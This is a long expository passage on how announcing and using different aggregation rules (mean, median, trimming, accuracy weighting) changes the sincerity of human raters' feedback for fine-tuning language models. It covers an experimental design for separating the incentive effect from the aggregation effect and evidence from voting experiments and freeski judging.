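Hao and Duan designed a method for raters who want influence or pay over many rounds. In each round, every rater sees several pairs of responses. For each pair, she privately estimates the probability that the first response is correct, then reports a probability that may differ from her estimate. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports and uses it to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation. Afterwards, it learns the correct answers and adjusts the raters' weights. Each rater tries to maximise her expected total weight over the rounds.

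A carelessly chosen weighting formula can reward exaggeration. In Hao and Duan's example, a rater gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the truth (which is 0 or 1), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she believes the truth is 1 with probability 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 gives her an expected weight of 0.3, but a report of 0.8 gives her 0.6.

Their method gives all raters a weight of 1 at first and then applies

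new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

A rater scored by squared error does best, in expectation, by reporting her true belief. If her belief is 0.6, a report of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, while a report of 1 has one of 0.40. If the verified answers are wrong with probability at most ε, her best report differs from her belief by at most ε.

Hao and Duan also compared the platform's total squared error with that of the single most accurate rater, whom it could identify only in hindsight. With N raters, T rounds and α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), the difference is at most

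3√(T ln N / 2)

For five raters, this averages at most 0.12 per round over 500 rounds. Over 20 rounds the bound is 0.60, which is too loose to help, since always reporting 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.25. They prove that the median can't match this long-run guarantee because it never gives full weight to the best rater. In their conclusion, they also list the median as untruthful, although their proof about it concerns only accuracy and applies even when every rater is honest.

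In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the platform asked only one rater per round, the best rater's chance of being asked rose to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan then fine-tuned GPT-2 to say whether a radio channel was busy or idle, using 20 rounds of 20,000 training examples. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the highest win rate, which is the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model got right and the original got wrong. This measure leaves out questions that only the original model got right. The "raters" were radio receivers with different levels of noise, so the experiment does not test how people respond to the incentive.

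The guarantee also depends on how a team uses the weights. It holds for a rater who wants a high expected weight, but not for one competing for a prize that goes only to the top scorer, because that rater may gain by risking extreme reports.

The method is hard to apply to ordinary preference data mainly because it needs correct answers. A team could use the panel's majority choice instead, but the formula would then reward raters for predicting the majority. A rater who prefers A, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the panel will choose B, would maximise her expected weight by reporting 0.3 for A. Even with correct answers, one rater gradually comes to determine the result. That may be sensible when the question is whether a road is congested, but it is much harder to defend when raters disagree about what makes a good answer.

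## Designing an experiment that separates the effects

Theory predicts that a switch from the mean to the median will make some raters more sincere and others less, depending on whether they want influence over the model or pay for agreeing with colleagues. A team can find out how its own raters respond by telling one group that it will use the mean and another that it will use the median. If it then applies both rules to each group's ratings, it can separate the incentive effect from the aggregation effect.

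### A protocol with two arms

Suppose a team wants to compare the mean (rule A) with the median (rule B) in panels of five.

1. Before collecting any ratings, write down the responses, the outcome and the analysis. Include some responses that raters will probably disagree about, since those give them the most reason to misreport, and some on which they will mostly agree.
2. Recruit raters with an invitation that mentions neither rule. Once they have agreed to take part, sort them into panels at random and assign half of the panels to each arm, the usual name for a group in a randomised experiment.
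3. Tell one arm that the team will average the five scores and train a model on the result. Tell the other arm that it will take the middle score. Show both arms the same example scores, such as 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, but give each arm only the result of its own rule (a mean of 5 or a median of 4).
4. Check that raters have understood, then have every panel score the same responses. Pay the same amount per item whatever people answer, and show nobody any results until the end.
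5. Train one model on the first arm's ratings using the mean, and another on the second arm's ratings using the median. The team has then kept its word to every rater.
6. Run both rules on the ratings from both arms.

The team should also state in the instructions that researchers will analyse the ratings in other ways, as in the last step. If the team trains extra models to see how the crossed combinations behave, it should use those models only for research.

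Two arms fill all four cells, written here as Y(applied rule, announced rule):

| | Raters expected the mean | Raters expected the median |
|---|---|---|
| Team applies the mean | Y(A, A) | Y(A, B) |
| Team applies the median | Y(B, A) | Y(B, B) |

Comparing the two cells in a column gives an aggregation effect, and comparing the two cells in a row gives an incentive effect. The interaction is the difference between the two aggregation effects.

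The columns now contain different people, although the two effects are defined for a single panel. Random assignment removes any systematic difference between the arms, but chance differences remain, and they add much more error to the estimate of the incentive effect than to that of the aggregation effect. Suppose panel results have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a panel's mean and median have a correlation of 0.8. With 63 panels per arm, the standard error is 0.08 points for the aggregation effect and 0.18 for the incentive effect. A team with enough panels to measure the incentive effect will therefore usually have enough to measure both.

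Responses that raters agree about provide a check, because a rater who expects the panel to share their view gains little by exaggerating. If scores for these responses also differ between arms, the announcement has probably changed something besides the incentive to exaggerate, such as how carefully raters read.

### How many panels the team needs

For a comparison between two arms, the usual approximation is

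panels per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations of the panel results. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63 panels per arm, or 315 raters in panels of five, and twice that for the whole experiment. Halving the effect quadruples the requirement to about 250 panels per arm.

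The effect of half a standard deviation is relative to the spread among panels. The mean of five independent raters varies less than a single rater does, so the same shift is only about 0.22 of a standard deviation among individuals. If the team cared only about the mean, it could compare the 315 individuals in each arm directly and have the same power. It needs panels for the median and other rules whose results depend on which raters are grouped together.

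The effect also shrinks if few raters respond to the announcement. Suppose the mean would move by half a standard deviation if every rater responded, but only one in five does. The shift is then a tenth of a standard deviation, and the team would need about 1,570 panels per arm to detect it. A null result from 63 panels would be weak evidence that nobody misreports.

Asking each panel to rate more responses is cheaper than recruiting more panels, but it helps less. Suppose lasting differences between panels have a variance of 0.64, and each response adds separate noise with a variance of 4. A panel's average over m responses then has a variance of 0.64 + 4/m. To detect a shift of half a point, the team needs 53 panels per arm if each rates 20 responses and 44 if each rates 80. It needs at least 41 per arm no matter how many responses each panel rates.

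### Raters per item and artificial panels

How many people should rate each item depends partly on what the team measures. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined this for tests that compare AI models. The researchers simulated ratings based on five real datasets and made one model worse than another by a known amount. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual one to five raters per item were often too few for a repeatable result. Researchers generally needed more than ten raters per item to capture the spread of opinion. If they only checked whether a model matched the majority vote, many items with a few raters each worked better. About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the researchers divided them well.

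Other studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more repeatable on a fixed budget. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) got more stable rankings of systems from one rating on each document than from two ratings on half as many documents. That comparison stopped at two ratings per document, so it is weak evidence about panels of ten or more.

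These studies cover how to compare models when people's opinions stay the same. In an experiment on announced rules, panel size can change the ratings, because each rater controls a fifth of the mean in a panel of five but only a tenth in a panel of ten. The team should therefore keep the panel size it plans to use in practice and gain precision by adding more panels.

It can also regroup its raters after the experiment. Any five people from the same arm could have formed a panel if they rated the same responses, heard the same announcement and never saw or discussed each other's answers. An arm of 315 raters contains about 25 billion possible panels of five. Averaging over a large random sample of them removes the chance variation due to the original grouping, but the uncertainty still depends on there being only 315 raters.

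Regrouping is not safe if panel members knew each other, as five doctors from one hospital might, because they may have adjusted their ratings to how they expected those colleagues to rate. The artificial panels should also be the same size as the announced ones, because raters who believed they had a fifth of the influence might have answered differently in a panel of 50.

The team can estimate uncertainty with the same bootstrap over raters as in re-aggregation, then form panels from the sampled raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring that the same person rated many items. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and simulated two models, one with 30% of its answers scrambled. With 5,000 ratings, drawing whole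 raters gave a p-value of 0.045 for the difference in accuracy. Drawing new raters for each item gave 0.019, which overstates the strength of the evidence. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation preserved the batches.

### Control arms and sincere ratings

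The two arms show how ratings differ between two announcements. Many teams have never announced a rule and also need to know how announcing one would change ratings. They can measure this by adding a third arm in which raters hear nothing about aggregation. If the team currently uses the mean without saying so, the difference between this arm and the announced-mean arm is the effect of disclosure.

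In a fourth arm, the team tells raters that it will not use their ratings to train any model, and keeps that promise. These raters have no outcome incentive, so their answers may be close to sincere, but they may also take less care. The team can check for carelessness by timing them and repeating some questions, and should treat their ratings as an approximation of sincere ones. Each extra arm needs about as many panels as each of the original two.

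The team can separate the two effects without this fourth arm, but it needs some idea of the sincere ratings to judge which announcement produces better ratings. Suppose the five scores in a panel have an average standard deviation of 3.5 when raters expect a mean and 2.5 when they expect a median. Announcing a median instead of a mean reduced the spread by 1 point, whatever the raters' sincere scores are. If those sincere scores have a spread of 2.5, announcing a median stopped raters from exaggerating, but if the sincere spread is 3.5, it led them to hide their disagreement or lose interest.

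A separate group of raters who know nothing about the experiment can also compare the models from all four arms, without being told which rule produced which. The same raters should assess every model. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) stresses that a fair comparison must judge competing systems against the same panel. If the team judged each arm's model by that arm's own ratings, a model could do well by matching exaggerated scores. The outside raters' preferences show which model they like, but not how far the original raters departed from their sincere opinions.

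### Other ways to separate the effects

Teams that cannot recruit two large arms have several alternatives.

| Design | What it measures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Separate arms | Both effects | The arms differ only by chance and by what raters hear |
| Same raters under both rules | Both effects, with fewer people | Experience with one rule does not affect ratings under the next |
| An actual change of rule | Both effects, in a working project | Nothing else changed the ratings at the same time |
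| A lottery between the rules | The aggregation effect, and the incentive effect if the odds differ between arms | Ratings change steadily with the odds |
| Assigned ideals | Both effects, and the distance from sincere ratings | People treat an assigned ideal like an opinion of their own |

Testing the same raters under both announcements requires fewer people because a harsh rater is harsh under both. If a panel's results under the two announcements have a correlation of 0.7, 19 panels are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which would take 126 panels if each saw only one announcement. Half of the panels should start with each announcement, and the team should give raters different responses under each one so that they can't repeat their earlier scores.

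When an organisation changes its aggregation rule and has saved the individual ratings, an analyst can run both rules on the ratings from before and after. Judging panels in sports such as halfpipe can provide such data. The responses, instructions or raters may have changed too, and a comparable project that kept its old rule helps account for this. If the spread of scores rises by 0.6 in the project that changed its rule and by 0.2 in the other, the analyst would attribute 0.4 to the rule change, assuming that both projects would otherwise have followed the same trend.

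In a lottery, the team tells raters that it will choose between the mean and the median at random after they have answered, so it can apply either rule without deceiving them. If everyone hears the same odds, the experiment measures only the aggregation effect. The team could tell one arm that the mean has a 90% chance and the other that it has a 10% chance, but the difference in ratings may be misleadingly small. Suppose the other four raters report 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the fifth wants a result of 8. Any report from 4 to 10 gives a median of 4, but a report of 10 brings the mean closest to 8. Reporting 10 is therefore the fifth rater's best choice even if the mean has only a 1% chance.

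Economists often assign preferences to participants in their experiments. A team could tell a participant that their ideal result is 3 and pay them more the closer the panel's result comes to 3. The team then knows the participant's sincere answer and can measure each misreport directly. These experiments can show whether people are able to work out how to influence a rule, but not whether ordinary raters care enough to do it, because the experimenter pays participants to care.

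Work on budget votes suggests that the difference matters. In the laboratory, Puppe and Rollmann found that participants voted strategically under the mean when the best strategy was easy to identify. They then ran a field experiment with real preferences, reported in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022). They invited 510 students in 30 groups of 17 to divide €100 per group between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. They told half of the groups that the mean vote would decide, and the other half that the median would. The 140 students who took part voted much the same way under both rules, and the votes were no more spread out under the mean. Afterwards, five of the 74 voters under the mean (6.8%) and six of the 66 under the median (9.1%) said they had not voted for the division they preferred.

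With 74 voters in one group and 66 in the other, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the average vote of nearly half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. The students also had little at stake in either project. Even so, the contrast with the laboratory is a reason not to predict the size of an effect in a feedback project from its size among people with assigned ideals.

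### When raters misunderstand the rule

Raters can respond only to the rule as they understand it. A team can test their understanding by showing them five scores and asking what happens to the result if one rater changes a 6 to a 10. If many raters in a pilot study answer incorrectly, the team should improve its explanation. Once the experiment has started, the team should keep all raters in the main analysis, even those who fail the test. The median may be harder to understand than the mean, so removing raters who fail could shrink the median arm more and leave the two arms with different kinds of raters.

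A fuller explanation does not always help. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a payment method that economists use to get honest estimates of probability. Students learned the chance that the experimenters had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and had only to report that chance back. A report of q gave them the following chances of winning $8:

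1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red

1 − q² if the urn was blue

If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time. Danz and colleagues knew the correct answer in every round, so they could count false reports without guessing what anyone believed.

All the students heard that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning. Those who also saw the exact chances gave false reports 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for those who did not. The false reports in the better-informed group tended to lie closer to 50%. This may be because a report nearer the middle gives a much better chance of winning if the less likely urn turns up, and only a slightly worse chance if it doesn't. Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any report. This group gave false reports 32.5% of the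 time, although the improvement over the group that saw the exact chances without the calculator could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

How the incentives are explained can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment that had found men to be more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men chose to compete in a tournament. Danz and colleagues got the same result when participants did not see the exact incentives, but the gap in confidence disappeared when participants saw them.

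A team that announces a median with a detailed explanation might likewise get less sincere ratings than a team that explains less. The team could test this by adding an arm in which raters are told only that the rule makes honest scores their best choice, with details available on request. Only one of the 60 students in the less-informed group asked for the details. The team couldn't honestly tell raters under a mean that honest scores are their best choice, and under a median this would be true only for raters who care about the score of each response and whose pay doesn't depend on agreement.

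A team may also want to know whether raters are confused by the task or dislike the choice that theory recommends. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) distinguish tests of behaviour within a mechanism from tests that show people its incentives directly. In the 2022 study, most participants failed to choose the supposedly best pair of lotteries even when they saw the lotteries without the question about urns. An equivalent test for raters with assigned ideals would ask them to choose from a list of possible panel results and payments. If they choose badly, a clearer description of the median will probably not solve the problem.

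### Changes in effort and in beliefs about the model

An announcement can change ratings without leading anyone to misreport. Raters who hear that the team will use a median may decide that their own score rarely matters and read less carefully. The team would see this in shorter working times and less consistent answers to repeated questions. The measured incentive effect is still the announcement's total effect on the ratings, but the team should not attribute all of it to strategic rating. It should also not limit the analysis to careful raters, because the announcement may have affected who was careful.

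In the budget experiment, Puppe and Rollmann expected people to feel more influential under the mean, where every vote moves the result. On average, a vote moved the result by €4.48 under the mean and €7.90 under the median. Voters under the mean rated their influence slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Under both rules, most voters overestimated their influence. A team that wants to know whether its announcement makes raters feel powerless should ask them, because raters' actual influence is a poor predictor of how influential they feel.

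The announcement may also affect what raters believe about the model. If a team says it uses a median "to protect the model from extreme ratings", raters may conclude that the model is fragile and prefer more cautious responses. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give evidence that such beliefs affect ratings. They asked people to choose between pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Both videos showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car drove faster, so that a mistake could end badly. Before choosing, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video.

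People who had seen the crashes made more cautious choices than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one who saw the crashes will be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

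The result depends on heavy filtering. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, kept 146 after quality checks, and analysed 46 in each group, using only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. They applied the filters after assigning people to groups, so the videos may have influenced which people and answers remained. The study suggests that a vivid demonstration can shift choices. A sentence about aggregation is a much weaker hint and may have no effect.

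To limit the problem, the team should describe both rules in the same neutral language, without giving reasons for them. It can also show both arms the same examples of the current model's work before they start. Dandekar and colleagues recommend choosing representative examples, since a selection that hides the model's failures would manipulate the raters. Afterwards, the team can ask raters how capable they think the model is and compare the answers between arms.

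Accurate rater beliefs about what the model can do can also improve the trained policy. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent moved at random half of the time, feedback from simulated raters who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the raters assumed it never moved at random. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, the false assumption led to a better return (3.1 compared with 1.5). A sincere rating can therefore be unhelpful if the rater misjudges what the model can do, though correcting that misjudgment does not always help.

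### Raters who drop out or remember the other rule

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only while people stay in the experiment. In the budget experiment, 29.0% of the invited students voted under the mean and 25.9% under the median. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 255 people invited under each rule, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 11 percentage points or more.

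Participation may depend on whether people know about other voting rules. Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira (2023), in *The expressive power of voting rules*, asked 1,977 people in the UK to vote on how to lift the first Covid-19 lockdown. A vote counted only if the person agreed to answer extra questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between voting rules when people knew only their own. Among those who had also heard about other rules, turnout was 83% for a rule that let people express a ranking and 77% for one that let them name only a single option. The announcement in each arm of a feedback study should therefore describe only that arm's rule.

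Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira's results also suggest that people who voted insincerely, whether through strategy or inattention, were less likely to go through with their vote. So an arm can appear more sincere because its strategic raters have left. The team should record how many people leave each arm after hearing the rule, and pay promptly for completed work to keep them. It can also calculate how far the missing ratings could shift an arm's average. If 90% of an arm's raters finish and give a response an average score of 6 out of 10, the average for the full arm could be anywhere from 5.4 to 6.4, depending on the scores the others would have given. That much missing data would leave an incentive effect of half a point uncertain. If a panel loses a member, the team can form artificial panels of five from the remaining raters, but this does not correct for any bias caused by who left.

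Raters who work under both rules may carry habits from one to the other, so someone who has learned to exaggerate under a mean may keep doing so under a median. In one group studied by Danz and colleagues, participants learned about the incentives gradually from the feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A team can detect carry-over by checking whether the effect depends on which rule came first. If it does, the ratings from the first half still form an ordinary two-arm experiment, though with less power than planned. Separate arms can have the same problem if raters discuss the project in an online forum. At the end, the team should ask all raters which rule they thought applied.

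### When training continues for several rounds

The protocol separates the effects most cleanly in a single round, in which everyone rates the same saved responses. Once each arm rates new responses from its own retrained model, a gap between the arms' scores could arise because the raters answer differently or because one rule has produced a better model.

Raters may also change their standards as the responses improve. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) warns of this "annotation drift" in evaluations that show people better and better models. A team can check for it by including the same 20 or so first-round responses in every later round, without marking them as old. If their average score falls from 6.0 to 5.4, the raters have become about 0.6 points harsher on those responses. Adding 0.6 to the other scores from that round is reasonable only if the change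 is similar for good and bad responses. Recruiting new raters for each round avoids the drift, but they will lack regular raters' experience.

After several rounds, comparing the two arms' final models still shows the total effect of announcing and using one rule instead of the other, but the arms no longer supply the crossed cells. To find Y(median, mean) for the whole process, the team would have to train each new model with the median while its raters still expected the mean, which would deceive them. The team could approximate this honestly with a lottery. It would divide its panels into separate groups, each with its own model, and tell them that each group has an 80% chance of the mean and a 20% chance of the median for all rounds. Some groups would then train with the rule they thought less likely. The team would have to conceal the draw until the end, and raters might still guess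 it from how the responses changed.

Most teams could not afford to train enough models for this. They can instead measure both effects on the shared responses from the first round and report the difference between the final models as a single total.

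## What experiments and rule changes have shown

Evidence on how people respond to an announced rule comes mainly from elections, budget votes and sports judging. Most of the studies are laboratory experiments that assign each participant an ideal outcome. A few cover real institutions, where people's motives are genuine but other things may have changed along with the rule.

### Elections counted under two rules

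Van der Straeten and colleagues held 92 laboratory elections with a single round and 92 with a run-off between the top two candidates. Most groups had 21 voters. Each voter received a position on a line from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. The researchers drew one election at random and paid each voter 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus the distance between the voter's position and the winner's. The voters' positions covered the line evenly, so the centrist at 10 would have beaten any other candidate head-to-head. The table gives the share of elections that this centrist won, or would have won under the other rule.

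| | Votes cast in single-round elections | Votes cast in elections with a run-off |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round rule applied | 49% | 37% |
| Run-off rule applied | 71% | 58% |

Run-offs helped the centrist by 9 percentage points. The expected gain based on the single-round votes alone was 22 points, but people voted differently when they knew there would be a run-off, which reduced the gain by 13 points.

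The aggregation effect had to favour the centrist, who needs to come first in a single-round election but only second in the first round when there is a run-off. Van der Straeten and colleagues trace the more surprising incentive effect to what voters learned. Each group voted four times under each system and saw the results every time. In single-round elections, votes gradually concentrated on two candidates. The centrist was sometimes one of them, and some voters near the ends of the line then had to choose the centrist as the nearer of the two. With a run-off, three candidates stayed in contention, so these voters could move to the candidate at 6 or 14 instead, and the centrist increasingly came third. The centrist's chance of winning fell from 67% in the first run-off election to 48% in the fourth, but showed no clear trend in the single-round elections.

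The incentive effect is less certain than it looks in the table. It is statistically significant if we treat all the elections as independent (one-sided p = 0.015). But successive elections in a series had the same voters, and when the researchers used one average per series, the p-value rose to 0.11. The total effect could be due to chance in either analysis. Van der Straeten and colleagues also regard their incentive effect as an upper bound for real elections, because their voters were mostly students with money at stake and several chances to practise.

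Voters could adapt in this way only because they saw the earlier results. Raters who never learn how their panel scored a response have much less information to use in adapting their ratings.

### Three ballots in Ontario and a reform in Norway

*Assessing the psychological and mechanical impact of electoral rules* describes a study during a Canadian provincial election in which people voted under three systems. The first was the existing system, first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. The second was the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out and that candidate's ballots pass to the next choice marked on each. The third was proportional representation. The study found that proportional representation would have added the equivalent of about one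 party to the legislature, weighting parties by size, and that the mechanical effect was much larger than the psychological one.

In a report from the Three Ontario Votes project, apparently on the same survey, 12% of the 4,178 participants gave their first choice under the alternative vote to a different party from the one they chose under first past the post. Under proportional representation, 18% switched. The next table shows the project's figures and, in the middle column, a simple calculation that divides the 107 seats in proportion to the votes actually cast in the election.

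| Party | Seats won under first past the post | Seats in proportion to the same votes | Project's estimate, using votes cast for proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 53 | 40 | 36 |
| Progressive Conservative | 37 | 38 | 31 |
| New Democratic | 17 | 24 | 31 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The difference between the first and second columns of seats is the aggregation effect, and the difference between the second and third is roughly the incentive effect. The Liberals lose 13 seats because of the new rule and another four because people vote differently. The New Democrats gain seven from each effect. The Progressive Conservatives would gain one seat if votes stayed the same, but the change in votes takes away seven. Changed votes can therefore matter more for a single party even when the rule has the larger effect on the legislature as a whole.

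These figures are rough. The project's formula gave other parties only one seat for about 6% of the vote, so it was not purely proportional. The participants were volunteers, and only 10.5% of them voted Progressive Conservative, compared with 35.4% in the real election, so the project gave each of these voters a weight of 3.4. The ballots also had no effect on who governed Ontario, which may have made people more willing to support a small party.

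Under the alternative vote, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and the project's figures suggest one reason. Voters spread their first choices more widely. After weighting, the Greens' share rose from 2.9% of actual votes to 6.5% of first choices, mostly at the larger parties' expense. But when a Green candidate is eliminated, the ballots go to the next choice. Most Green supporters ranked the New Democrats or the Liberals second, so the count concentrates many of these votes again.

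*Mechanical and Psychological Effects of Electoral Reform* (2011) examines the switch in Norway's municipal elections from the d'Hondt formula for allocating seats to modified Sainte-Laguë. Both formulas divide each party's votes by a series of numbers and give the seats to the highest results. D'Hondt divides by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and modified Sainte-Laguë by 1.4, 3, 5, 7 and so on. If three parties with 58%, 28% and 14% of the vote compete for five seats, d'Hondt gives them four, one and none, while modified Sainte-Laguë gives them three, one and one.

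The Norwegian study used a large set of counterfactual election results to separate the two effects. It found substantial psychological effects, although the reform was fairly small. People may therefore respond even to a minor change in a team's aggregation rule. However, political parties have far more reason to study a seat formula and adjust to it than most raters have to study an aggregation rule.

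### Mean against median in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann put 120 participants into groups of five and asked each group to divide 100 units among three projects. Half of the groups used the mean, and the others used the rescaled medians of the earlier budget example, a rule known as the normalised median. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. A perfect match paid 200 points, but a result that differed by a total of 10 units paid only 64. For each set of ideals, group members voted five times without knowing one another's ideals and three times knowing them.

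The researchers chose ideals for which theory predicts the same result under the mean and the normalised median. One set came from the budget example, in which the first person's ideal is (20, 20, 60). Under the mean, each person should give everything to one project. Three people would choose the third project, one would choose the first and one would choose the second, for a mean of (20, 20, 60). The first person's misreport under the normalised median leads to the same result.

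The predicted total effect is therefore zero, but the rule still matters. Taking the median of the extreme votes would give the third project the entire budget, so the aggregation effect is large, and an equally large incentive effect cancels it.

| | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that exactly matched the person's ideal | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Votes that matched the predicted equilibrium | 35.8% | 17.0% |
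| Average payoff per round, in points | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Under the mean, participants soon learned to exaggerate. When they didn't know the others' ideals, 21% of votes were sincere in the first round and 2% in the fifth. Nearly half of all votes came within 10% of the predicted strategy. But when some people's best vote was to support a project other than their favourite, only 11% of votes matched the prediction.

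The median tripled the share of sincere votes, but about four in five were still insincere. The measure is strict, since a vote that missed the ideal by one unit counted as insincere. Even so, the result is far from the theory, which predicted sincere votes in 18 of the 20 roles. Many of the insincere votes did not hurt the voters who cast them. About 60% of all votes under the median were best responses if everyone else was sincere, because most people could not move the median in their favour. Participants whose own ideals determined the result were more often sincere than the rest (30% against 16%). A few participants said afterwards that they had tried to "irritate the others".

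A team that announces a median therefore can't assume it has collected sincere ratings, even if the misreports leave the median itself unchanged.

In two of the four sets of ideals, one person could gain by misreporting under the normalised median, as in the budget example. None of the participants in that position found the best misreport, even when they knew everyone's ideals. A rule that isn't strategyproof can therefore still be hard to exploit.

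Payoffs were higher under the median, even though theory predicted identical results. This is a total effect, combining the new rule with the different votes, and the participants had a financial incentive. In Puppe and Rollmann's later field experiment, where students voted on real projects, which rule was announced made no detectable difference to the votes.

### Removing the highest and lowest scores

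Trimming, a compromise between the mean and the median, removes some of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. NVIDIA's recipe, which keeps the three scores that agree most, is similar. Many organisations trim scores because they expect it to discourage exaggeration. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) argue in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* that trimming barely does so unless it removes everything except the median.

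Suppose five people want results of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. The rule removes the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three, which economists call an Olympic mean. If everyone reports sincerely, the result is 35. The person who wants 85 can't raise it by reporting 100, because the rule removes the top report either way. But the person who wants 65 can raise the result to about 42 by reporting 100. The report of 85 then counts toward the average, so the person who wants 85 also gains by exaggerating. The people who want low results have similar reasons to report 0.

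In equilibrium, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, as they are under a plain mean. Their mean is 40 and their Olympic mean is 33. Because the reports are the same under both rules, the whole difference is an aggregation effect.

Louis and colleagues tested this on 135 students in Cyprus. In groups of five, they chose a number from 1 to 100, and each student lost a point for every unit between the result and the ideal assigned to them. Forty-five students used each rule, for up to 80 rounds. Students knew everyone's ideals and could watch the others' votes change on screen before the round closed. The table gives average distances.

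| | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From vote to ideal, all voters | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| From vote to ideal, voter with the middle ideal | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| From vote to ideal, voters with the highest and lowest ideals | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| From group result to the middle ideal | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |

Overall, the Olympic mean reduced misreporting by less than a point, which could be due to chance. The median reduced it by nearly eight points, mostly among people whose ideals were between the extremes. Those with the highest and lowest ideals misreported as much under the median as under the mean, perhaps because their votes rarely affected the result and they had no reason to choose carefully.

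The results of the votes were closer to the strategic prediction than to the sincere one. For the mean and the Olympic mean, Louis and colleagues found that a mixture weighted 77% toward the strategic prediction and 23% toward the sincere one described the results well. An analyst who predicted the effect of trimming from sincere ratings would therefore have been wrong for many groups. The later journal version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off person.

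People who see the other votes live can respond to one another until nobody wants to change their vote, which favours the equilibrium prediction. Few raters have this much information. A rater who works alone and knows only that the team will drop the top and bottom scores would have to guess which scores those are.

### Freeski judges before and after trimming

The main evidence from a working panel comes from sport. In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the average of five judges' scores. From then on, panels had six judges, or occasionally seven, and the organisers removed the highest and lowest scores before averaging.

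Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, used 29,383 scores from 5,305 runs to test whether judges treated skiers from their own country differently after trimming began. Before trimming, judges gave compatriots 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's competitions and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards, they gave compatriots 0.10 points less than the rest of the panel in men's competitions and 0.21 more in women's.

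They then estimated a model of the form

judge's score = a × compatriot + c × (compatriot after the change) + run effect + judge's effect that season

where a is the bias before trimming and c is how much it changed. The run effect absorbs everything that all judges could see, including how well the skier performed. The last term allows for a judge who is strict or generous with everyone that season. The estimates are in points, with standard errors in brackets.

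| Competitions | Bias before trimming | Change | Bias after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | −0.240 (0.168) | 0.125 |
| Men's qualifications | 0.214 | −0.078 (0.178) | 0.136 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | −0.530 (0.220) | 0.105 |
| Women's qualifications | 0.387 | −0.403 (0.247) | −0.016 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | −0.009 (0.495) | 0.468 |

Overall, the bias was clearly different from zero before the change, and afterwards it was not (p = 0.319). Comparing those two results does not test whether the bias fell, so it is not strong evidence for trimming. The estimated fall of 0.240 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.57 to +0.09, so the data are compatible with the bias disappearing and also with no change. The fall in men's finals is statistically significant on its own. In women's finals, where the stakes are just as high, the estimate barely moved, though it is very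 imprecise.

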